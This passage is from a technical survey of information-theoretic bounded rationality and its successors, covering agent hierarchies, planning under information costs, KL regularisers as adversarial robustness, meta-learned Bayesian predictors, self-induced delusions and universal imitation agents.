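As β₃ goes to zero, the penalty for using the world-state directly grows without limit, so the agent has to rely on x, as in the serial case. As β₂ goes to infinity, the penalty for switching from one model's prior to another disappears, as in the parallel case. With a finite β₂, each switch takes resources, as it does when a computer loads a new set of parameters from memory. If all three information terms have the same weight, the total penalty is that weight times the total correlation, a measure of how far W, X and A are from being independent of each other. Genewein and colleagues point out that this makes it easy to add more variables.

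### Getting stuck

The solutions are harder to find than to write down. Genewein and colleagues iterated the equations as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which provably reaches the best solution in the one-step case. They had no such proof for the serial, parallel or general case, and they call their simulations toy examples.

They also found that the result of the iteration sometimes depended on its starting point. In the serial case, when processing was only lightly penalized, starting with roughly one percept per world-state worked much better than starting at random. In the parallel case with β₃ slightly above β₁, the iteration settled on solutions that used both stages, although leaving all the processing to the specialists would have been better.

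One problem with the serial equations arises when the agent's percepts carry no information and it always takes the action that is best on average. Every percept then leads to the same action, so the agent has no reason to change how it perceives. This solution satisfies all the equations however heavily information processing is penalized. An iteration that starts there stays there, even if better perception would increase utility by more than the added penalty.

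Gottwald and Braun partly resolved the question in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018). They extended the equations to any number of steps and showed that updating one step at a time converges, because each update is a convex problem when the other steps stay fixed. But it may converge to a local optimum that depends on the starting point. In their simulations this made little difference to averages over many conditions, but they still recommend repeating the calculation several times before comparing two systems on a single task.

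### Larger systems of agents

Gottwald and Braun used the extended theory to study how a group of agents should organise itself when each can process only up to a fixed amount of information. With these limits, a hierarchy can outperform any single agent in the group without the discount that the medical example relied on.

Their example is a call centre that receives 24 kinds of calls, on three topics with two subtopics each. Giving the best answer to every call would take 4.6 bits. One of the ten operators can process 1.6 bits and the others only 0.1 bits each. A good arrangement is for the most capable operator to sort calls by topic and pass them to three others, who forward them to six specialists. If the first operator can process only 1 bit and a second can process 0.5, it is better for these two to sort each call independently, so that their combined choices determine which of eight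 specialists answers it.

Gottwald and Braun then compared all the architectures with up to three steps and ten agents that their assumptions allowed, on twelve utility functions and under 148 sets of caps. The best six were all strict hierarchies. In these, the agents who chose the final action could see the world-state directly, while in the worst systems they had to rely on reports from others. Systems generally did better the more these agents specialised. However, most agents had equal caps, and Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that this favours some architectures.

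### Sequences of decisions

The Markov decision process is the standard model for an agent that has to consider where each action will take it. In this model, every action brings a reward and leads to a new state. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016), which Genewein co-authored, adds a penalty for deliberation to it. The value of an action then includes the free energy of the state it leads to, discounted because it lies in the future. A second parameter sets how much the agent plans for the best or the worst case when it is unsure how the environment works.

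They proved that their algorithm converges to a unique solution. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor, which was 0.9 in their simulations. The proof doesn't solve the problem from 2015 because it takes the prior policies as given, while the 2015 equations also optimise them.

In the simulations, an agent crosses a grid that contains holes and some tiles that push the agent in an unknown direction. When the agent can deliberate only a little, its steps are partly random, so it avoids narrow corridors next to holes and takes a wide one. An optimistic agent chooses the wide corridor with the unknown tiles, while a pessimistic agent chooses the one without them. When they can deliberate more, both take narrow shortcuts, but only the optimistic agent takes the one with unknown tiles.

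*Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, 2017) combined planning with an optimised prior. The agent has to cross a four-by-four grid with obstacles and can switch to a coarser view that groups four cells into one. Larsson and colleagues had to modify the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, because a prior that is the same everywhere can include moves that are impossible in some cells. As β falls, the agent starts to plan on the coarser grid. Optimising the prior makes a large difference at intermediate values of β. An agent with unlimited resources gets a value of −4.22 from the starting cell. At β = 0.5, a limited agent gets −4.33 with the optimised prior and −7.39 with a fixed one.

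The designers chose the coarse cells themselves, much as Genewein and colleagues chose the categories in their recommender example. In *Q-Search Trees*, Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2019) instead used an algorithm to choose which parts of a map to merge. It balances the relevant information kept in the simplified map against the resources a more detailed map would require, so agents with different resources get different maps. The merged areas still have to be squares made of four smaller squares. Later work on such trees includes *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (2025).

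### Circuits and neural networks

Two other papers are about how a physical or learning system could carry out these calculations. In *Bio-inspired feedback-circuit implementation of discrete, free energy optimizing, winner-take-all computations*, Genewein and Braun (2016) designed analog circuits from capacitors, variable resistors and other components that could have counterparts in neurons. The circuits implement the exponential rule in continuous time. An option gains probability when its utility is growing faster than the average over all options, and loses probability otherwise. These gains and losses cancel out, so the probabilities still sum to one and the circuit doesn't need to compute Z and divide by it.

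However, errors accumulate in these circuits. Genewein and Braun added noise to the components that copy signals, at a level about a thousand times weaker than the strongest input. Circuits that stored the logarithms of the probabilities were off by some percentage points, while those that stored the probabilities themselves failed completely and produced values outside the range from zero to one. The circuits also handle only a single decision step, with no percept or choice of model in between.

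Peng, Genewein and colleagues (2018) returned to the serial case in *An information-theoretic on-line update principle for perception-action coupling*. Their agent uses a small neural network for perception. It perceives one world-state, takes one action, and adjusts its parameters slightly according to the utility it gets and the information it used, rather than evaluating every action in every world-state.

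In the predator–prey example, the agent learned to make the same distinctions as in 2015, and the objective reached the same value after about 50,000 updates. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best solution, so their agreement doesn't prove that either did. The new method depends heavily on the learning rates, which had to differ between perception and action.

Peng and colleagues then had a simulated robot learn to lift four kinds of mugs from camera images, with no handle, a handle on the left, a handle on the right, or two handles. When the penalty for processing information was low, the robot learned the best action for each mug. When they raised the penalty for choosing an action, it either lifted with both hands or did nothing, and its network learned to distinguish only mugs with handles from mugs without. When they also raised the penalty for perception, it always lifted with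 both hands, which works for three of the four kinds.

The robot's hardware didn't require these limits. Peng and colleagues argue that restricting a system that could do more creates abstractions that help it generalise, but they didn't test the robot on mugs it had never seen.

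## 2019 to 2026: from costly decisions to agents as predictors

By 2021, Genewein, Ortega and Grau-Moya were publishing together at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Most of their joint work there is about neural networks that learn to predict, and it makes little use of a penalty on information. In one paper, however, they reused the formula from Ortega and Braun's theory and gave it a second interpretation.

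### A penalty that guards against wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which play the role of utility. Engineers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the agent's policy close to a reference policy. For a single decision, the penalised reward is the free energy of the earlier theory. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) cites Ortega and Braun for this kind of penalty. It shows that an agent maximising the penalised reward also prepares for the worst that an imaginary opponent could do to its rewards.

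The opponent knows the policy p(a) and subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action. A negative Δ(a) raises the reward. The changes must satisfy

Σₐ p₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

so the opponent can't cut one reward without raising another. Its most damaging choice is

Δ(a) = (1/β) log [p(a) / p₀(a)]

The average of these cuts over the policy equals the KL penalty, D(p‖p₀)/β. The free energy is therefore the expected reward the agent still gets against this opponent.

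In the earlier example with utilities of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better action with probability 0.731 at β = 1. The opponent then lowers the reward for that action from 1 to 0.620 and raises the reward for the other from 0 to 0.620. Because the rewards are now equal, the agent can't gain by changing its policy. If the agent always picked the better action, the opponent could lower its reward almost to 0.307 by greatly raising the reward for the other action, which the agent would never collect.

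| Policy | Worst case at β = 1 | Worst case at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, one half each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exponential rule | 0.620 | 0.785 |
| Always the better action | 0.307 | 0.769 |

Ortega and Lee had described this game for single decisions in 2014. Brekelmans and colleagues extended the analysis to sequences of decisions and to a wider family of penalties. In one simulation, an agent on a grid earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the opponent cuts the reward for stepping onto the goal and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protects the agent against larger changes but lowers the reward the agent can count on.

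The guarantee covers only changes that satisfy the constraint, and β determines how large those can be. Engineers who suspect that a reward function is wrong, perhaps because a system learned it from human preferences, still have to judge how wrong it might be. The result also makes behaviour harder to interpret, because an agent that follows the exponential rule may have limited processing capacity or may be hedging against a mistaken reward.

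### Prediction learned from many tasks

The larger change at DeepMind was to treat agents as predictors. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, which Genewein co-authored, explain how a neural network can come to behave like a Bayesian reasoner although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. The training repeats these steps:

1. Clear the network's memory and pick a task at random, such as a coin with a certain bias, without revealing which task it is.
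2. Generate a sequence from the task.
3. Let the network predict each item from the ones before it, and penalise it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

Because the network doesn't know which task it faces, the lowest average loss belongs to a predictor that averages over all the tasks. It weights each task θ by its probability given the data so far:

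π(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

Suppose one of two equally likely coins is tossed repeatedly. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.1. Before the first toss, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. If the toss lands heads, the probability that it is the first coin rises to 0.9, so the next prediction for heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

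After training, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts through its memory alone, so it no longer has to work through Bayes' rule explicitly. Genewein's theory of abstraction left out the computation needed to find a good prior. Here that computation happens during training, but the objective still doesn't include it.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang, Genewein and colleagues, 2020) tested whether real networks reach this ideal. The researchers trained ten networks on each of 14 tasks with known optimal solutions, in episodes of 20 steps. Ten of the tasks were prediction tasks, and four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks' predictions and earnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal agents.

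Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained networks with those of the Bayesian agents by training additional networks to translate between them. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent preserved the outputs well, but translating in the other direction was less accurate. They suspect that the trained networks keep unnecessary details, such as the order of coin tosses. A Bayesian predictor only has to count heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. The match between internal states is weak evidence on its own, because on the bandit tasks even untrained networks scored well on this measure.

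*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) contains the current version of the theory. The network's expected excess log loss is D(ξ‖π), where ξ is the Bayesian mixture over tasks and π is the network. This loss is zero only if the two agree, so a network becomes a Bayesian predictor if it has enough capacity and its training fully converges. Genewein and colleagues caution that large language models may not meet these conditions and may also receive inputs unlike those in their training. They expect models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

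They trained neural networks on tosses of coins with random biases, then looked for a prefix, a short sequence placed before the data, that would adapt a network to a new target. In theory, a suitable prefix exists for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, because enough tosses with 20% heads would concentrate a Bayesian predictor's beliefs around that bias. No prefix can prepare the predictor for an even mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, because any sequence of tosses concentrates its beliefs around one bias. The networks showed the same limit, and adapting them to the mixture required changing their weights.

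However, prefixes made of arbitrary vectors of numbers worked better than any sequence of actual tosses of the same length, and they even made untrained networks predict well. The Bayesian theory doesn't explain this, because an ideal predictor cannot receive such inputs.

### With and without a price on information

The best prior policy in Genewein's theory of abstraction and the Bayesian predictor solve the same minimisation problem. In the theory of abstraction, the average divergence from the prior is I(W;A) plus a term that vanishes when the prior equals the agent's average behaviour. For a predictor π, the corresponding identity is

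Σ_θ P(θ) D(P(x|θ)‖π) = I(Θ;X) + D(ξ‖π)

where x is a whole sequence. The last term is the excess loss from the 2025 paper. It vanishes when π equals ξ, the average of the task distributions. What remains is the mutual information between task and data, which is the average extra loss from not knowing the task in advance.

| | Theory of abstraction | Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | World-state | Task |
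| Distributions to average | The agent's policies | The tasks' data distributions |
| Best average | Optimal prior policy | Bayesian mixture |
| Remaining divergence | I(W;A) | I(Θ;X) |
| Price of information | 1/β per nat | None |

For the two coins, this extra loss averages 0.53 bits on the first toss and 0.21 bits on the second. Over a long sequence, the total approaches one bit, which is the information needed to identify the coin.

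The formulas are similar, but the theories differ in what the agent can change. A decision-maker chooses its policies, so it can reduce I(W;A) by responding to different situations in the same way. A predictor can't reduce I(Θ;X), which depends only on the tasks, such as how alike two coins are. Its objective also has no β for trading accuracy against information. The similarity between the formulas doesn't show that one theory developed from the other.

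An ideal predictor therefore ignores only differences that don't affect its predictions, such as the order of the tosses. Genewein's decision-maker also gives up useful distinctions when they require too much information processing. Mikulik and colleagues note that training doesn't explicitly reward a network for keeping its memory as simple as possible, which fits their finding that the networks kept more detail than they needed. A network that is too small has to give up useful distinctions, but the Bayesian theory doesn't determine which ones. Mikulik and colleagues leave the behaviour of such suboptimal networks to further study.

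Standard Bayesian agents also lack the attitudes to uncertainty that Grau-Moya, Genewein and others built into their 2016 planning model, where a parameter made the agent optimistic or pessimistic. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected return regardless of risk, and it is indifferent to ambiguity, so it acts in an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the probabilities. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to the training procedure that make agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity without a parameter in the decision rule, and reports that these changes worked in classic decision-making experiments.

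### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

A good predictor can still go wrong when it starts to act. Suppose the predictor of the two coins writes the first "heads" itself, and a real coin produces the next toss. The predictor's own output contains no information about the coin, so its predicted probability of heads should stay at 0.5. If it treats that output as evidence, it predicts 0.82, and a second "heads" of its own would raise this to 0.89.

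Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a delusion. Genewein and Grau-Moya were also among the authors. The difference lies in one factor of Bayes' rule. For an action a followed by an observation o, the two ways to update are

Action as evidence: P(θ | a,o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ,a)

Action as the agent's own choice: P(θ | do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ,a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action the agent chose without knowing θ. The second rule omits P(a|θ), so the agent learns only from the effects of its action.

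The problem arises easily when a model learns from people who have information it lacks. In one example, an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's behaviour learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance of winning is one half.

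Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five options. One paid off 75% of the time, and each of the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who chose the best option 60% of the time. When the agent treated its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them and settled on a wrong option in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more and picked the best option in 14 of the last 15 choices across three runs. Three runs of 20 rounds are only an illustration, but the formulas predict the same pattern.

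The second agent uses Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933 in which an agent draws a task from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would in that task. Ortega and colleagues had already used it in 2019, relying on a derivation that Ortega and Braun published in 2010, shortly before their theory of bounded rationality. Thompson sampling adds randomness because the agent doesn't know which task it faces, whereas a bounded-rational agent with a low β chooses partly at random because it can't process enough information.

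To prevent delusions, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the network act during training and then having the expert reveal what they would have done there. The network's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. This method needs an expert who can respond to situations that the network's actions create. In 2021 they described getting the same result from recordings alone as an open problem. They also note that delusions matter little when observations soon reveal the task, because the real evidence then outweighs the false evidence.

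Language models face the same difficulty because their own output becomes part of the conversation they respond to. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps mentioning cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. If later models were trained on such text, it would reinforce the error.

### Universal prediction, with and without rewards

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a long report on how AI might develop beyond human level. In the report, AGI means a system about as capable as a typical human, and ASI means one that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. The report uses AIXI, an idealised agent devised by co-author Marcus Hutter, as a theoretical upper limit. AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, predicts with a Bayesian mixture over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, and plans its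 actions to maximise reward.

The report connects AIXI to current systems through compression. If a predictor gives an event probability p, a coder can store the event in −log₂ p bits, so a lower log loss means a shorter file. An event with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.5 takes a full bit. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model on internet text can be seen as approximating universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. Under AIXI's recipe, adding planning to such a predictor would produce a general agent. They say this argument supports the current approach to AI but is neither complete nor conclusive.

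In the same section, they mention Ortega and Braun's theory in one sentence, as one of several frameworks that offer a complementary view of intelligence. They don't use it to derive the predictor or to say how a system should divide its limited computation.

They also argue that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing resources for small gains. Built-in assumptions make the search more efficient, but they can also impose a limit that more computation won't remove. In lossy compression, a program too short to reproduce some data exactly may still capture most of its structure, but in general one can't know how good the short programs are without running them. Genewein could calculate the rate-utility curves in his earlier examples because he had specified the utilities and the probabilities of a few world-states. Such curves can't be calculated in advance for data with unknown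 structure.

The closest parallel to Genewein's doctoral work is an argument that the report attributes to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Humans can take in and communicate information only slowly, which forces them to form abstractions. Digital systems have much faster inputs and outputs, so they may not need such coarse abstractions and might form different ones or none. This resembles Genewein's 2013 hypothesis, applied to machines with fewer limits. Genewein and colleagues add that training on human data seems to give models human abstractions at least to some degree, but they are unsure whether that is enough.

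They discuss this doubt further as the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mainly from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to discover new ones in raw data. The researchers ask whether a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, and consider it highly improbable. Their report also lists recent achievements by AI, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. Such results show how much a model can do with existing concepts, but they don't settle whether a model can discover the kind of concept Lerchner has in mind.

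Delusions are on the report's list of problems that might require major changes to current methods. Genewein and colleagues say that newer models have improved on all of these problems, and leave open whether any will become a fundamental obstacle.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, starts from a similar universal mixture but removes reward from the definition of an agent. Each hypothesis in the mixture is a program that generates both actions and observations. The agent updates its beliefs from observations alone and samples its actions from the hypotheses that remain plausible. It aims to take the action that the world would have produced in its place, as an apprentice cook tries to take the step that the chef would have taken next.

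Ortega proves that if a computable rule generates the target actions, the total expected KL divergence between them and the agent's actions is finite. Large deviations can therefore occur only finitely often. The proof assumes that the environment sometimes supplies the next action and the agent chooses it at other times. The observations may include rewards, and an agent can learn to maximise them, but maximising reward is only one of many patterns it could learn.

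This departs clearly from the theory Ortega developed with Braun, which started from utility and used β to set the trade-off between utility and the information processing needed to pursue it. The two still have something in common, since Ortega describes imitation as finding a short program that keeps what is essential and discards what is incidental. But the new theory doesn't limit the resources the agent can use to find that program. In a plain-language version, Ortega acknowledges that the construction is an ideal that no practical system can compute. Imitation can also fail if the demonstrations cover mostly easy cases while the agent has to act in hard ones. And because the guarantee is about matching the world's actions, an agent that learns from bad demonstrations will reliably act badly.
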